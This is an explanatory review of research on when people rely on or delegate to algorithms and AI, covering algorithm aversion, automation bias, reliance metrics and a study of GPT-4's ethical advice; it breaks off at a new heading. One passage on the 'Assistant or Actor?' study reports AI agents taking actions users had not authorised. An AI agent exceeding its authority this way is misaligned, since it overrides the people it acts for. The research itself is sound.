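# Does seeing AI outperform humans make people more willing to cede control to it?

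## What it means to cede control, and how studies measure it

Psychologists, economists and computer scientists study when people rely on a machine's output to settle a question they could have settled themselves. The machine may be a statistical formula that forecasts students' grades, an autopilot, or an AI agent (a program that makes decisions and acts towards a user's goals). In each case, a person can keep the decision, share it or give it away. The evidence is mixed on whether people give away more of the decision as the machine gets better, or after they have seen it outperform a human.

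Algorithms outperformed people at many forecasting tasks long before modern AI. In this literature, an algorithm is any evidence-based formula or rule for making a forecast. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) cites the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 review of 20 forecasting studies, which found that algorithms did better than human judges, and a later analysis of 136 studies, which put their average advantage at 10%. Experts and laypeople still often preferred human forecasters. One reason is that anyone who watches a system perform for long also sees it make mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, people who had watched a model beat a human were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform. People can also see a superior system as a threat, so a radiologist who sees a program read scans better than she does may have reason to keep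 it out of her hospital as well as reason to use it.

### Four outcomes

"Ceding control" covers at least four different things. The mildest is following advice, as when a driver has planned one route but takes another that the navigation app suggests. Delegation means letting the AI carry out or decide a particular task while keeping the power to take it back, as when someone asks an agent to book a flight and can still cancel the ticket. Decision authority is a standing right to make decisions that take effect without a human's approval. A bank gives a model this authority when it lets the model refuse small loans and no employee reviews the refusals. The fourth, regarding humans as replaceable, is a belief rather than an act. A parent who sees a tutoring program explain fractions well may conclude that it could fill the maths teacher's role without loss, though plenty of people could believe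 this and still think the program should not replace the teacher.

Evidence about one of these ways of ceding control transfers badly to the others. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that even choosing an adviser and using its advice are psychologically different, because people are attached to their own intuitions and may endorse an adviser but then fail to act on its recommendations. The form of the question also affects the result. Someone who would move 40% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate when allowed to adjust their own appears to accept its advice in part. If the same person had to choose one estimate or the other, they may well keep their own and be counted as rejecting the advice.

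The gap widens when the AI can act. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before, each of whom rated nine of 45 everyday scenarios. In 41% of the ratings, people wanted the AI to do "a lot" or all of the task. But when asked how far the AI should take the lead in a team with a human, they averaged only 2.65 on a five-point scale, and they trusted such a team (3.43) more than an AI agent alone (3.02). One respondent wanted an agent to work "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people judge execution, leadership and final authority separately. The ratings support this conclusion better than the written answers, only 8.8% of which explicitly reserved a right to review, approve or override.

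The line between delegating a task and granting authority over it is also unclear. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The agent contacts an approver only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch. The framework lists "meaningless approvals" as an open problem at the approver level. Delegating and granting authority are hard to tell apart there, because a person who approves everything without reading it still formally holds the authority.

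People's beliefs about whether AI can replace workers may not match how much control they cede to it. A doctor may follow an AI's suggestions every day and still think it can't replace doctors. A manager may be sure that a chatbot could do his translators' work without ever having used one.

### How people come to see superior performance

A capability demonstration is any event that shows a person how well an AI performs. Experimenters often use a stated accuracy figure, such as "this model is right 90% of the time", which is easy to provide and vary, but people do not always interpret it as a statistician would. In a deception-detection task, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that stating an accuracy of only 50% still raised people's trust in the machine's predictions. Expressing the 50% as a frequency nearly eliminated the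 effect. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies made accuracy figures easier to understand but did not necessarily improve how people relied on the system.

Trial-by-trial feedback shows people each prediction next to the true outcome. When people read an AI's outputs, such as a legal memo or personal advice, they get no score and must judge the quality themselves, and those who do not know the subject may mistake good writing for good advice. News of a landmark, such as a program's victory over a champion, shows a system at its best on a task that most of the audience will never need to hand over. Long personal use comes closest to the decisions people face, but they learn only about the outputs they check.

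These methods differ in how much failure they show people. A stated accuracy of 90% and a run of ten predictions with one miss give much the same information about accuracy, but only the run shows people a specific mistake. This difference plausibly explains some of the disagreement between studies of "seeing the AI do better".

### Aversion, appreciation and automation bias

Algorithm aversion means choosing a human over an algorithm that performs as well or better. Algorithm appreciation means giving advice more weight when it appears to come from an algorithm than when it appears to come from a person. Despite their names, the two are not opposites, because appreciation is about how far people shift their judgment toward advice rather than whom they choose.

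In their simplest test of algorithm appreciation, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice (163 pounds, one pound off the truth), and let them revise their guesses. Half believed the advice came from an algorithm, and they moved 45% of the way towards it on average. The other half believed it came from other people and moved 30%. Nobody had seen the adviser perform, so the experiment measures what people already assume about algorithms and doesn't show how seeing one perform would affect their reliance on it.

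People probably don't share one general attitude towards algorithms. *In Praise of Computation*, which calls its findings preliminary, reports that people choosing between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings split about evenly. Many shifted towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, but many others did not.

Automation bias is the opposite failure, in which people follow an automated system's output, or miss its failures, when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, divides it into omission errors, where people overlook a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, where they follow the aid without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In one experiment, 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, some of them with an automated monitoring aid. Skitka told the students with the aid that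 it was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. When the aid failed to flag six of the 100 events, these students missed an average of 2.44 of the six, compared with 0.18 among students who had no aid. When it gave wrong instructions on six other events, they followed an average of 3.92 of them.

In the same experiment, the students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than those without it (88.67 against 83.68), so a biased user can perform better than an unaided one. The aided students also underrated the aid, guessing it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, which shows that people can rely too heavily on a machine even when they underestimate its accuracy.

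### Putting a number on reliance

Experiments on advice usually follow the judge-advisor framework. A participant (the "judge") gives a first answer, receives advice, and gives a final answer. Where the answer is a number, the standard measure is the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If someone's first estimate is 40, the advice is 60 and the final estimate is 50, the person has moved 10 of the 20 points toward the advice, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means that they adopted it fully. According to Logg and colleagues, someone who receives the estimate of one randomly chosen person should generally average it with their own, which is a weight of 0.5, but people typically move only 30–35% of the way.

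The formula can give extreme weights when the first estimate is close to the advice, and it gives none when the two are equal. A participant who starts at 58, hears 60 and ends at 55 gets a weight of −1.5, while one who starts at 60 gets no weight at all. Researchers therefore exclude or adjust such cases. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), for example, drops cases in which the first estimate and the advice are less than five units apart, and limits the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. On that measure, its participants gave 0.41 to a personal AI and 0.44 to a human expert. Averages can also hide differences between participants, since a mean of 0.5 could come from everyone moving halfway to the advice, or from half adopting it and half ignoring it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore looks first at how often people changed their answer,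 and then at how far. AI advice moved more people than human advice in three of its four tasks, but fewer in the fourth, which was about sarcasm.

For yes-or-no decisions, researchers can't measure how far a person moved toward the AI's answer, so they count decisions instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two common ratios. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. The switch fraction is the better guide to reliance because it excludes cases where the person agreed with the AI from the start and so ceded no control.

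None of these numbers measures whether the advice was good. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two measures of it. Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they started out wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they started out right and the AI was wrong. Both measures are necessary. If an AI is right in 90 cases out of 100 and a user accepts every answer, the user is right 90% of the time and scores a perfect 1 on relative AI reliance. But the user scores 0 on relative self-reliance, because they never correct the AI's mistakes and so add nothing to its accuracy.

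### When handing over is the better bet

A simple benchmark for a single decision is to delegate if the AI is more likely to be right than you are. If a clerk checking invoices for duplicates judges 80 in 100 correctly and the AI judges 90, handing 100 invoices to the AI cuts the expected number of errors from 20 to 10.

People apply the rule to the accuracies they believe in, which can be far from the true ones. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants used AI recommendations to estimate whether people in photographs were over 21. They put about 0.03 more weight on the AI for every ten points more accurate they believed it to be, and about 0.03 less for every ten points more confident they were in their own judgement. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found a similar link between believed accuracy and outright delegation. A demonstration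 of AI capability could therefore change people's behaviour by changing how accurate they believe the AI is.

But the benchmark leaves out a lot, including information that only the human has. The AI's 90% is an average over invoices. If a supplier has just told the clerk on the phone that he sent the same bill twice, she should handle that invoice herself, whatever the averages are. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accounts for this by distinguishing what the human or the AI could achieve alone from what someone could achieve by optimally combining the information in both predictions. Full delegation gives up any gain from combining them.

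Errors also differ in cost. Suppose the AI's ten errors all let a duplicate through, at $500 each, while the clerk's twenty all delay a genuine invoice, at $10 each. The AI's errors then cost $5,000 and the clerk's $200, even though the AI is more accurate.

Ceding control also affects who is accountable for the result. When a payment goes wrong, the auditor will want to talk to a person, and that person may reasonably refuse to vouch for a decision she did not make. Authority affects effort too. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model an employer who can give the final say to an employee or to an AI whose choices fit the employer's interests better. If the employer needs the employee to put effort into learning about the options, the employer is sometimes better off leaving the decision with the employee, and even investing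 less in making the AI reliable.

Calling an AI's answer "right" also assumes that people agree on the aim. Invoices have a correct answer, but the question of which patients a clinic should see first may not have one. In that case, a high score shows only that the AI's answers match those of whoever wrote the answer key.

Finally, some handovers are hard to undo. The clerk can take back next week's invoices, but a firm that has dismissed its clerks cannot quickly take the work back. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, compares tasks that differ in privacy, stakes and reversibility. It also examines whether users' dissatisfaction comes from the agent's errors or from actions they had not authorised. Accuracy figures would not reveal the second problem, because an agent can exceed its authority without making any errors.

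So a person who turns down a more accurate system has not necessarily made a mistake. Laboratory tasks tend to remove most of these complications by having clear right answers, paying equally for each correct response and leaving nothing at stake after the session. This makes errors easy to identify, but it also makes the results a weaker guide to granting decision authority, where the complications matter most.

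### What each kind of study can show about cause

A between-subject experiment assigns people at random to different conditions and compares the groups. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) recruited 1,994 people online to predict the outcomes of 40 speed dates with a model's help. Some participants read that the model's accuracy on earlier data was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95%, and others got no figure. The figures were true because the team had built four models with those accuracies, all of which made the same predictions on the 40 dates. Halfway through, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was 80% by design. The stated figure affected how often people switched to the model's answer, and the effect shrank once they had seen the model's actual score. Because the figures were assigned at random,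 they caused the difference between groups. The study tested only laypeople, on one low-stakes task in one sitting, for a bonus of at most ten cents per prediction.

An experiment that changes only the label on the advice, as Logg and colleagues' did, isolates the effect of the label. To measure the effect of seeing AI outperform humans, researchers need to compare people who have seen it with people who have not.

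Before-and-after surveys ask the public the same questions on either side of an event. A Swiss survey did this around the release of ChatGPT, asking people to choose among four levels of human control. Such surveys measure responses to a real demonstration of AI capability at a scale no laboratory can match. But almost everyone is exposed to the event, so there is no unexposed group for comparison, and anything else that happened in the same months could have changed the answers.

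A single survey provides even weaker evidence of cause. Wheeler and colleagues found that people who had already used AI for a task wanted it to do more of that task, by 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 4, after adjusting for trust, attitudes and other factors. Using AI may have made them want this, but it is just as possible that people who like handing a task over were the first to try AI.

Usage logs record what people do in real work, but they usually lack the user's first estimate, so they can't show whether the user would have reached the same decision alone. Trends in the logs are also hard to interpret. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who work with coding agents, found that the autonomy they reported giving their agents varied much more between developers than between activities. A rise in the average in a company's logs could therefore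 mean that each developer is giving agents more autonomy, or that more trusting developers have joined. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which looks at how software practitioners handle agents' requests for permission, warns against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as evidence that a user wants the system to make the same decision in future, because the user may be tired of the prompts.

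## Forecasting experiments: choosing between a person and a more accurate algorithm

Since the 1950s, psychologists have told stories about experts who refused to believe that a formula could outdo them. Dietvorst and colleagues tested this idea experimentally in 2015, and their paper popularized the term "algorithm aversion". Their algorithms were simple statistical models, so the results are a poor guide to what people think of AI today. But they remain the starting point for research on how people react when a machine outperforms a person but still makes mistakes.

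### Betting on a model or on a person

In the first of five experiments, 361 people in a university laboratory played the role of business school admissions officers. They read real applicants' files, including test scores and interview quality, and predicted each applicant's later percentile rank among their classmates. The ranking combined grades, classmates' respect and early career success. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information.

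Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups. The first group watched the model make 15 predictions and saw the true percentile after each. The second made 15 predictions themselves, with the same feedback. The third did both, and saw their own prediction, the model's and the true percentile side by side. The control group skipped this stage.

Everyone then faced ten more applicants and could earn $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth. Before starting, they had to choose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for all ten rounds. Choosing the model was a small act of delegation, with a little money at stake and no chance to take the task back.

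The model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Both sums are low, even though each prediction within five percentiles of the correct answer earned $1. The model came that close less than a fifth of the time, so people who watched it for 15 rounds saw it miss repeatedly, whether or not they also saw it beat a human.

The other experiments changed parts of this design. In one, all 206 participants watched both forecasters, and the team varied the payment rule. Two online experiments, with 410 and 1,036 participants, replaced the applicants with US states, which people ranked by number of departing airline passengers. The model's errors on this task were about half the size of people's. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model and an earlier participant instead of between the model and themselves.

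In all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had watched the model forecast were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. People who had watched both the model and the person were among the least likely to bet on the model. Yet across all five experiments, 610 of the 741 people who watched both had seen the model make the smaller average error.

The size of the drop between people who never saw the model perform and people who watched both forecasters varied a lot. The table gives the maximum drop, in percentage points, consistent with the published test statistics. The true drop was close to this maximum unless nearly everyone or nearly no one chose the model.

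| Task and rival | Average error, model vs human | Saw the model win | Largest possible drop | Largest possible drop among those who saw the model win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, oneself | 23.1 vs 26.7 percentiles | 61 of 90 | 41 points | 33 points |
| Airline ranks, oneself (410 people) | 4.3 vs 8.5 ranks | 92 of 99 | 13 points | 10 points |
| Airline ranks, oneself (1,036 people) | 4.4 vs 8.3 ranks | 232 of 257 | 16 points | 12 points |
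| Applicants, another person | 23.1 vs 26.7 percentiles | 60 of 89 | 24 points | 17 points |

The last column matters most for whether superior performance wins people over, and its results are less dramatic than the paper's reputation suggests. In the smaller airline experiment, the drop among people who had seen the model win could easily be chance (p = 0.11). The drop was clear in the larger experiment, which the team ran partly because similar earlier studies had given weaker results. The groups are also not quite comparable, because whether people saw the model win depended partly on how well they themselves forecast, and the other groups went through no such selection.

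The drop was smaller on the airline task, where the model's lead was much bigger. But the two tasks also differed in participants, pay and number of rounds, so the size of the lead may not be the reason. Dietvorst and colleagues accepted that people would presumably choose an algorithm with a large enough lead, even after seeing it make errors. They thought the question of how large a lead was enough might not be urgent, because algorithms rarely had a bigger lead than the ones they tested. That was reasonable in 2015, but AI systems have since gained much larger leads on many tasks.

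"Aversion" can be a misleading word for the result. Among participants in the larger airline experiment who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect predictions, most bet on it even after seeing it perform (55%, compared with 63% of those who had not seen it perform).

### Do people punish a machine's error more?

Dietvorst and colleagues' explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. A driver who takes a detour on a hunch and arrives late will probably keep trusting her hunches, but if her satnav had suggested the detour, she might stop trusting it.

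Participants' confidence ratings support this. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model on a five-point scale was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched only the model. Participants' average confidence in their own predictions was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among those who had watched only themselves, a difference that could be due to chance. Watching the model lowered confidence in it in all four experiments, while watching the human lowered confidence in the human in only one, even though the human's errors were larger.

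That was the only experiment in which the human was someone other than the participant. So participants may have been lenient partly towards themselves, rather than towards humans in general.

Other answers fit the explanation less well. In the larger airline experiment, the control group expected the model to rank 30.4 of the 50 states perfectly and expected to manage 16.7 themselves. People who had watched both forecasters expected 15.8 and 8.6. On this measure, their expectations of the model and of themselves were both about half the control group's, but still far above the true figures of 6.0 and 2.2. They were right to expect less of both, but wrong to then bet on themselves, the worse forecaster.

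Beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain why people bet on the human. In the first experiment, people who had watched both forecasters still thought the model was more accurate. After making their choice, they guessed that it came within five percentiles of the correct answer 37% of the time, compared with 32% for themselves. Across the experiments, when people were equally confident in the model and the human, most bet on the human.

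An economic model helps to separate the two motives. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, describes an evaluator who accepts a piece of work from a human or an algorithm when

$$E[q \mid s, g] \ge c_g$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the work, $s$ is a signal of that quality, $g$ is the type of source and $c_g$ is the evaluator's dislike of using that type. A low opinion of algorithms' ability reduces the left side, while a dislike of using them raises the right side. As the signal gets more precise, the evaluator's prior opinion matters less, but the dislike doesn't change. A convincing demonstration of capability should therefore persuade people who doubt the algorithm's ability but have much less effect on people who dislike using it.

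Participants who rated the two forecasters equally and still chose the human look more like the second kind. They didn't necessarily dislike machines. In most of the experiments, choosing the human meant choosing themselves, and they may just have preferred to make the forecasts themselves.

People's views about learning probably contributed too. Participants thought the model was better at weighing information consistently, but that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Someone who believes this will expect the model to keep making an error that a human would learn to avoid.

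Dietvorst and Bharti proposed a different explanation in 2020, which Antoniou summarises. They suggested that the larger an error already is, the less people mind if it grows. So if people think the algorithm won't give a near-perfect answer, they may prefer a riskier human forecaster, who will sometimes be badly wrong. The 2015 data don't fit this explanation well, because participants in every group thought the model was more likely than the human to make a perfect prediction.

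The kind of error may matter more than who makes it. *People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. These put participants off more than equally wrong mistakes that were harder to spot, both with a predictive model and with a large language model on a reasoning task. Participants also avoided another person who had made a blatant mistake, much as they avoided the algorithm. People may therefore not hold machines to a special standard. An algorithm could lose trust because some of its errors look stupid to a human, even when its average error is smaller than a person's. The findings come from a conference abstract that gives no effect sizes, so it's hard to know how much of the loss of trust blatant mistakes explain.

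### Advice from an algorithm that people have not seen perform

The experiments by Logg and colleagues in 2019 seem to show the opposite. Their photograph experiment, in which people moved further towards advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, had a clear right answer. They then tried tasks that sound less suited to a machine. In one, 215 people forecast the chart positions of pop songs. They moved 37% of the way towards advice they thought came from an algorithm, compared with 21% when they thought the same advice came from other people. In another, 286 people predicted how attractive, funny and enjoyable someone would find a possible date. They moved 38% towards the algorithm and 26% towards other people.

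Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academics, recruited largely through a mailing list for decision researchers, to predict the matchmaking result. The academics expected people to give human advice 14 points more weight, but people gave more weight to the algorithm's advice. By then, many researchers were citing the 2015 paper as proof that people dislike algorithms in general, although the paper never made that claim.

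People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's estimates, while the human advice was the estimate of one person picked at random from the same 314. To be as accurate as possible, participants should have adopted the algorithm's estimate outright and moved halfway towards the person's. They moved 34% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate and 24% towards the person's, so they underweighted the algorithm's advice by more.

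Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 US national security professionals, using the photograph task and three forecasts, one of which was whether Britain would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017. The online participants gave more weight to advice from the algorithm than to advice from human forecasters, while the professionals heavily discounted both. When the advice came from an algorithm, the online participants ended up more accurate than the professionals.

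That last result rests on three events, and the advice was poor on one of them. It gave a 12% chance that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016, and one did so days before the deadline. A professional who started at 40% and ignored the advice did better on that question than an amateur who followed it. The evidence that professionals resist advice is therefore stronger than the evidence that resisting it made them worse forecasters.

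### Why the two sets of results are compatible

Most of the apparent conflict arises because nobody in Logg and colleagues' experiments had seen the algorithm perform, while some of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups hadn't seen it perform either, and they preferred the model or were split between the model and a person, so the papers agree where their conditions overlap. People often start out favouring an algorithm, and some of them give up on it after seeing its errors.

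People are also less likely to choose an algorithm when the alternative is their own forecast. Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without showing anyone's performance, and asked 403 people which forecast should determine their bonus. The algorithm was chosen by 88% of people when the alternative was another participant's forecast, but by 66% when it was their own. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people were more willing to bet on the model against a stranger than against themselves. But seeing the model err made people less willing to bet on it even against a stranger, so seeing errors lowers support for the algorithm further.

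Whether people choose between sources or adjust their estimates towards advice seems to matter less. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whose advice to receive, 39 of 52 picked the algorithm over another participant, so choosing between sources doesn't seem to produce aversion to algorithms on its own. However, neither paper measured how far people moved towards the next piece of advice after seeing a run of errors.

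Castelo, Bos and Lehmann suggested another difference, that Logg and colleagues had people decide on behalf of others, while research on aversion had people decide for themselves. This could help explain why patients and shoppers resist algorithms, but not the 2015 results, because participants in those studies forecast the careers of strangers and the passenger numbers of US states.

### Letting people change the forecast

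If people reject an imperfect algorithm partly because they want a say, giving them a little control might make them more willing to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested this in three studies in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; final version 2018). Participants again chose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts, with money at stake. They were more willing to use the algorithm when they could modify its forecasts, even if only slightly.

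*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) offers the explanation that adjusting a prediction gives people a tangible sense of control and perhaps a feeling that the final decision is theirs.

People who can adjust a model's forecast only slightly may feel that they have kept control of a decision they have mostly handed over. Suppose a model predicts 70, the user would have said 40, and the rules let her change the model's figure by up to five points. The lowest answer she can give is 65, so she must move at least 25 of the 30 points towards the model. That is a weight of advice of at least 0.83, far higher than is usual when people are free to ignore advice.

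This makes it hard to call modification a cure for aversion. Letting users modify an algorithm's forecasts helps if the algorithm is better than they are, as it was in these tasks. But it would also make people more comfortable with a bad algorithm, and being able to make only small changes gives them little protection against a large error.

### Objective and subjective tasks

People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on what they think the task requires. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) asked people how much they would trust an algorithm or a qualified human with each of 26 tasks, including diagnosing heart disease, flying a plane, and finding someone a romantic partner. Participants favoured the human in 77% of the tasks, according to Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), who gave the same tasks to language models in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic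 Agents and Human Experts*. Trust in algorithms was higher for more objective tasks, such as picking stocks, where people could measure and quantify the result, and lower for tasks that depend on opinion or intuition, such as recommending jokes.

Two differences in method could explain why this result seems to contradict the songs and matchmaking experiments, where people gave the algorithm's advice more weight on matters of taste. Castelo and colleagues compared the algorithm with an expert in the task, while Logg and colleagues compared it with ordinary survey participants. Someone who prefers an algorithm to a crowd of strangers can still prefer an expert, such as a pilot, to the algorithm. Castelo and colleagues also asked for trust ratings, and people may rate a human more highly in the abstract but not act on that preference when given a specific number.

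A demonstration of capability can also do less when the task is subjective, because a high score won't convince people that a joke is funny if they didn't laugh at it.

### How well the original effect has held up

Two meta-analyses from 2025 cover hundreds of experiments on how people respond to AI. Both measure the difference between responses to AI and responses to humans in Cohen's d, the gap between the two averages divided by the spread of individual responses. A negative value means people responded less favourably to AI.

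*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pools 440 results from 76,142 participants over two decades and finds a small average aversion to AI, with an effect size of −0.21. This puts the average response to AI at about the 42nd percentile of responses to humans. The aversion shrank over time and was close to zero in the most recent years. Judgements of competence and performance improved most, which fits with people having seen AI get better, although methods and participants also changed over those years. The aversion was also smaller in more realistic experiments. Individual results vary so widely that a new experiment could plausibly find strong aversion or strong appreciation.

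The other meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), covers 163 studies and argues that people favour AI only when they see it as more capable than humans and think the task doesn't need a personal approach. When both conditions held, the average was 0.27 in AI's favour. When either failed, it was −0.50. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives predicting a product's sales as an example of a task that meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer fails the second, because patients want someone to consider their particular case, even though AI does it at least as well as people. People can also judge the same task differently. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal, while the applicants see it as very personal.

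On this account, seeing AI outperform humans should increase people's willingness to use it much more for sales forecasts than for diagnosis. But the evidence is correlational. Coders rated how capable AI seemed and how personal each task was, and the analysis compared results across studies. Nobody changed participants' views of AI's capability and measured the effect.

Both averages mostly measure whether people favour AI or a human, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues measured how much people's preference for the model fell after they watched it perform. Neither average is therefore a replication of the 2015 effect. People could become more favourable to AI every year and still react badly to its errors.

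Fewer studies test that reaction directly. Müller-Trede and colleagues ran a direct replication of an influential study of algorithm aversion and concluded that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion in that study. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (2025), Han and Ko found both parts of the older pattern. In their first experiment, 189 participants favoured an algorithmic financial adviser over a human one. In the second, 294 people received three rounds of advice, and a single error substantially reduced their trust, especially among those who knew more about finance. An explanation afterwards helped to restore it. This supports the claim that errors reduce trust in an algorithm. It doesn't show that they reduce trust more than a human's errors do, because the second experiment compared accurate with inaccurate advice and had no human adviser.

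Antoniou cites a 2024 experiment by Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf in which people who received information about performance became more willing to rely on an algorithm, though they still used it too little. In her own experiment, people judged whether answers to economic questions were correct, and did not systematically favour those labelled as coming from human economists over those from AI chatbots. This shows no sign of a general prejudice against AI, but it provides little evidence about delegation because nobody had to give up a decision of their own.

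When people still prefer humans, the preference can be slight. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (2025), van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues showed 46 online participants X-rays with advice on whether a bone was broken, supposedly from an AI or from other participants. Participants agreed with the two sources about equally often, but took 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the AI. The delay persisted in a second experiment, in which the human advice supposedly came from expert radiologists. Van Maanen and colleagues attributed the delay to extra caution, since they found no sign in their modelling that participants thought the AI's advice was less reliable.

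## Ethical advice: preferences before and after reading what the AI says

People can count an algorithm's errors when it makes forecasts, but ethical advice rarely has a right answer to check against. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot gives good advice about an affair has to read the advice and judge it for herself. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested whether reading such advice makes people more willing to take it from an AI. Their study is a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan for the main experiment in advance.

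### A columnist and a language model

The dilemmas came from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. Meincke and colleagues chose 20 letters published after GPT-4's release in March 2023, so that the model was less likely to have seen Appiah's answers. They had GPT-4 answer the same letters, giving it one of his replies as an example of style.

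For a pilot in autumn 2023, the researchers recruited 187 people: 100 online participants, 69 MBA students and 18 experts, who were academics and clergy. None of them knew who had written which reply. Some participants rated single replies for usefulness from 1 to 7, and GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Others saw both replies to a letter and picked the more useful one, choosing GPT-4's in 57% of cases. Online participants chose it 59.6% of the time, experts 55.5% and MBA students 51.3%, but only the online participants' preference was clearly more than chance.

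In the pilot, an AI roughly matched a respected human at writing advice that readers find useful. The pilot is weaker evidence that the AI's moral judgement was as good as Appiah's, because readers were rating the writing along with the substance. According to Penn Today, Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Terwiesch agreed, and said that knowing he could just ask ChatGPT had "taken the fun out of reading the original".

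### Three groups, two questions

In the main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 online participants to three groups. Each participant saw five of the 20 letters.

| Group | What participants saw | Question | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 people | The letter only | Whose advice would you prefer, a human expert's or an AI's? | 27.4% |
| 211 people | The letter and both replies, with sources named | Which reply is more useful to the reader? | 46.8% |
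| 212 people | The letter and both replies, with sources hidden | Which reply is more useful to the reader? | 53.7% |

Each person was in only one group, so the rise from 27.4% to 46.8% is a difference between groups, rather than a measured change in anyone's mind after seeing what the AI can do. Random assignment normally makes such a comparison fair, but the groups also answered different questions, and Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain part of the rise.

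Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* argues that people who ask for moral advice often want intimacy more than instruction. A man who has just discovered his wife's affair might want to talk to a human but still find the chatbot's reply more useful. He would count as averse to AI in the first group and as favouring it in the second, even though he had learned nothing about AI in between. It would have been more informative to ask the second group whose advice they would want next time.

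People in the first group had to imagine what a chatbot would write, while people in the second read replies from a model that had an example of Appiah's style to copy. Some of the rise may therefore be due to the model having a better prompt than most users would write.

Because of a programming error, participants also never got the attention checks planned for after each letter, so the only check left was a simple sum at the start. Meincke and colleagues suggest that this may have added noise and made the effects look smaller. That is likely if people were equally careless in every group. But the second group had two extra texts to read with every letter, which gave them more reason to skim, and people who click at random choose the AI half the time. Extra skimming would therefore have pulled the second group's figure towards 50% and exaggerated the rise. It couldn't explain much of the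 rise, however, because replacing a fifth of the first group's answers with random clicks would have raised the share choosing the AI only from 27.4% to about 32%.

For four of the 20 letters, the effect reversed, and people who had read the replies chose the AI less often than people who hadn't. These letters were less emotional than the others. One was about moving other people's unattended gear on a beach. Appiah had replied with clear instructions, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. This is some evidence that the content of the replies mattered, since a change of question alone would be unlikely to make the AI less popular specifically where its advice was vague. But Meincke and colleagues came up with this explanation after seeing the results, and four letters are too few to test it.

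The comparison between named and hidden sources doesn't have these problems. Both groups read the same replies and answered the same question, so the labels caused the seven-point difference. Some of the preference for a human expert therefore remains even after people read the AI's replies.

Meincke and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, but it may be partly respect for experts. Participants also rated how useful each reply was, and the estimates imply that naming the sources lowered the AI's average rating by about 0.15 points on the seven-point scale and raised the expert's by about 0.24. Comparing the AI's advice with an ordinary person's would help to separate algorithm aversion from respect for experts.

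All of these figures describe preferences about somebody else's letter. Participants imagined being the letter writer, but they didn't have to follow the advice or live with the result.

### Whether good advice makes the next advice more persuasive

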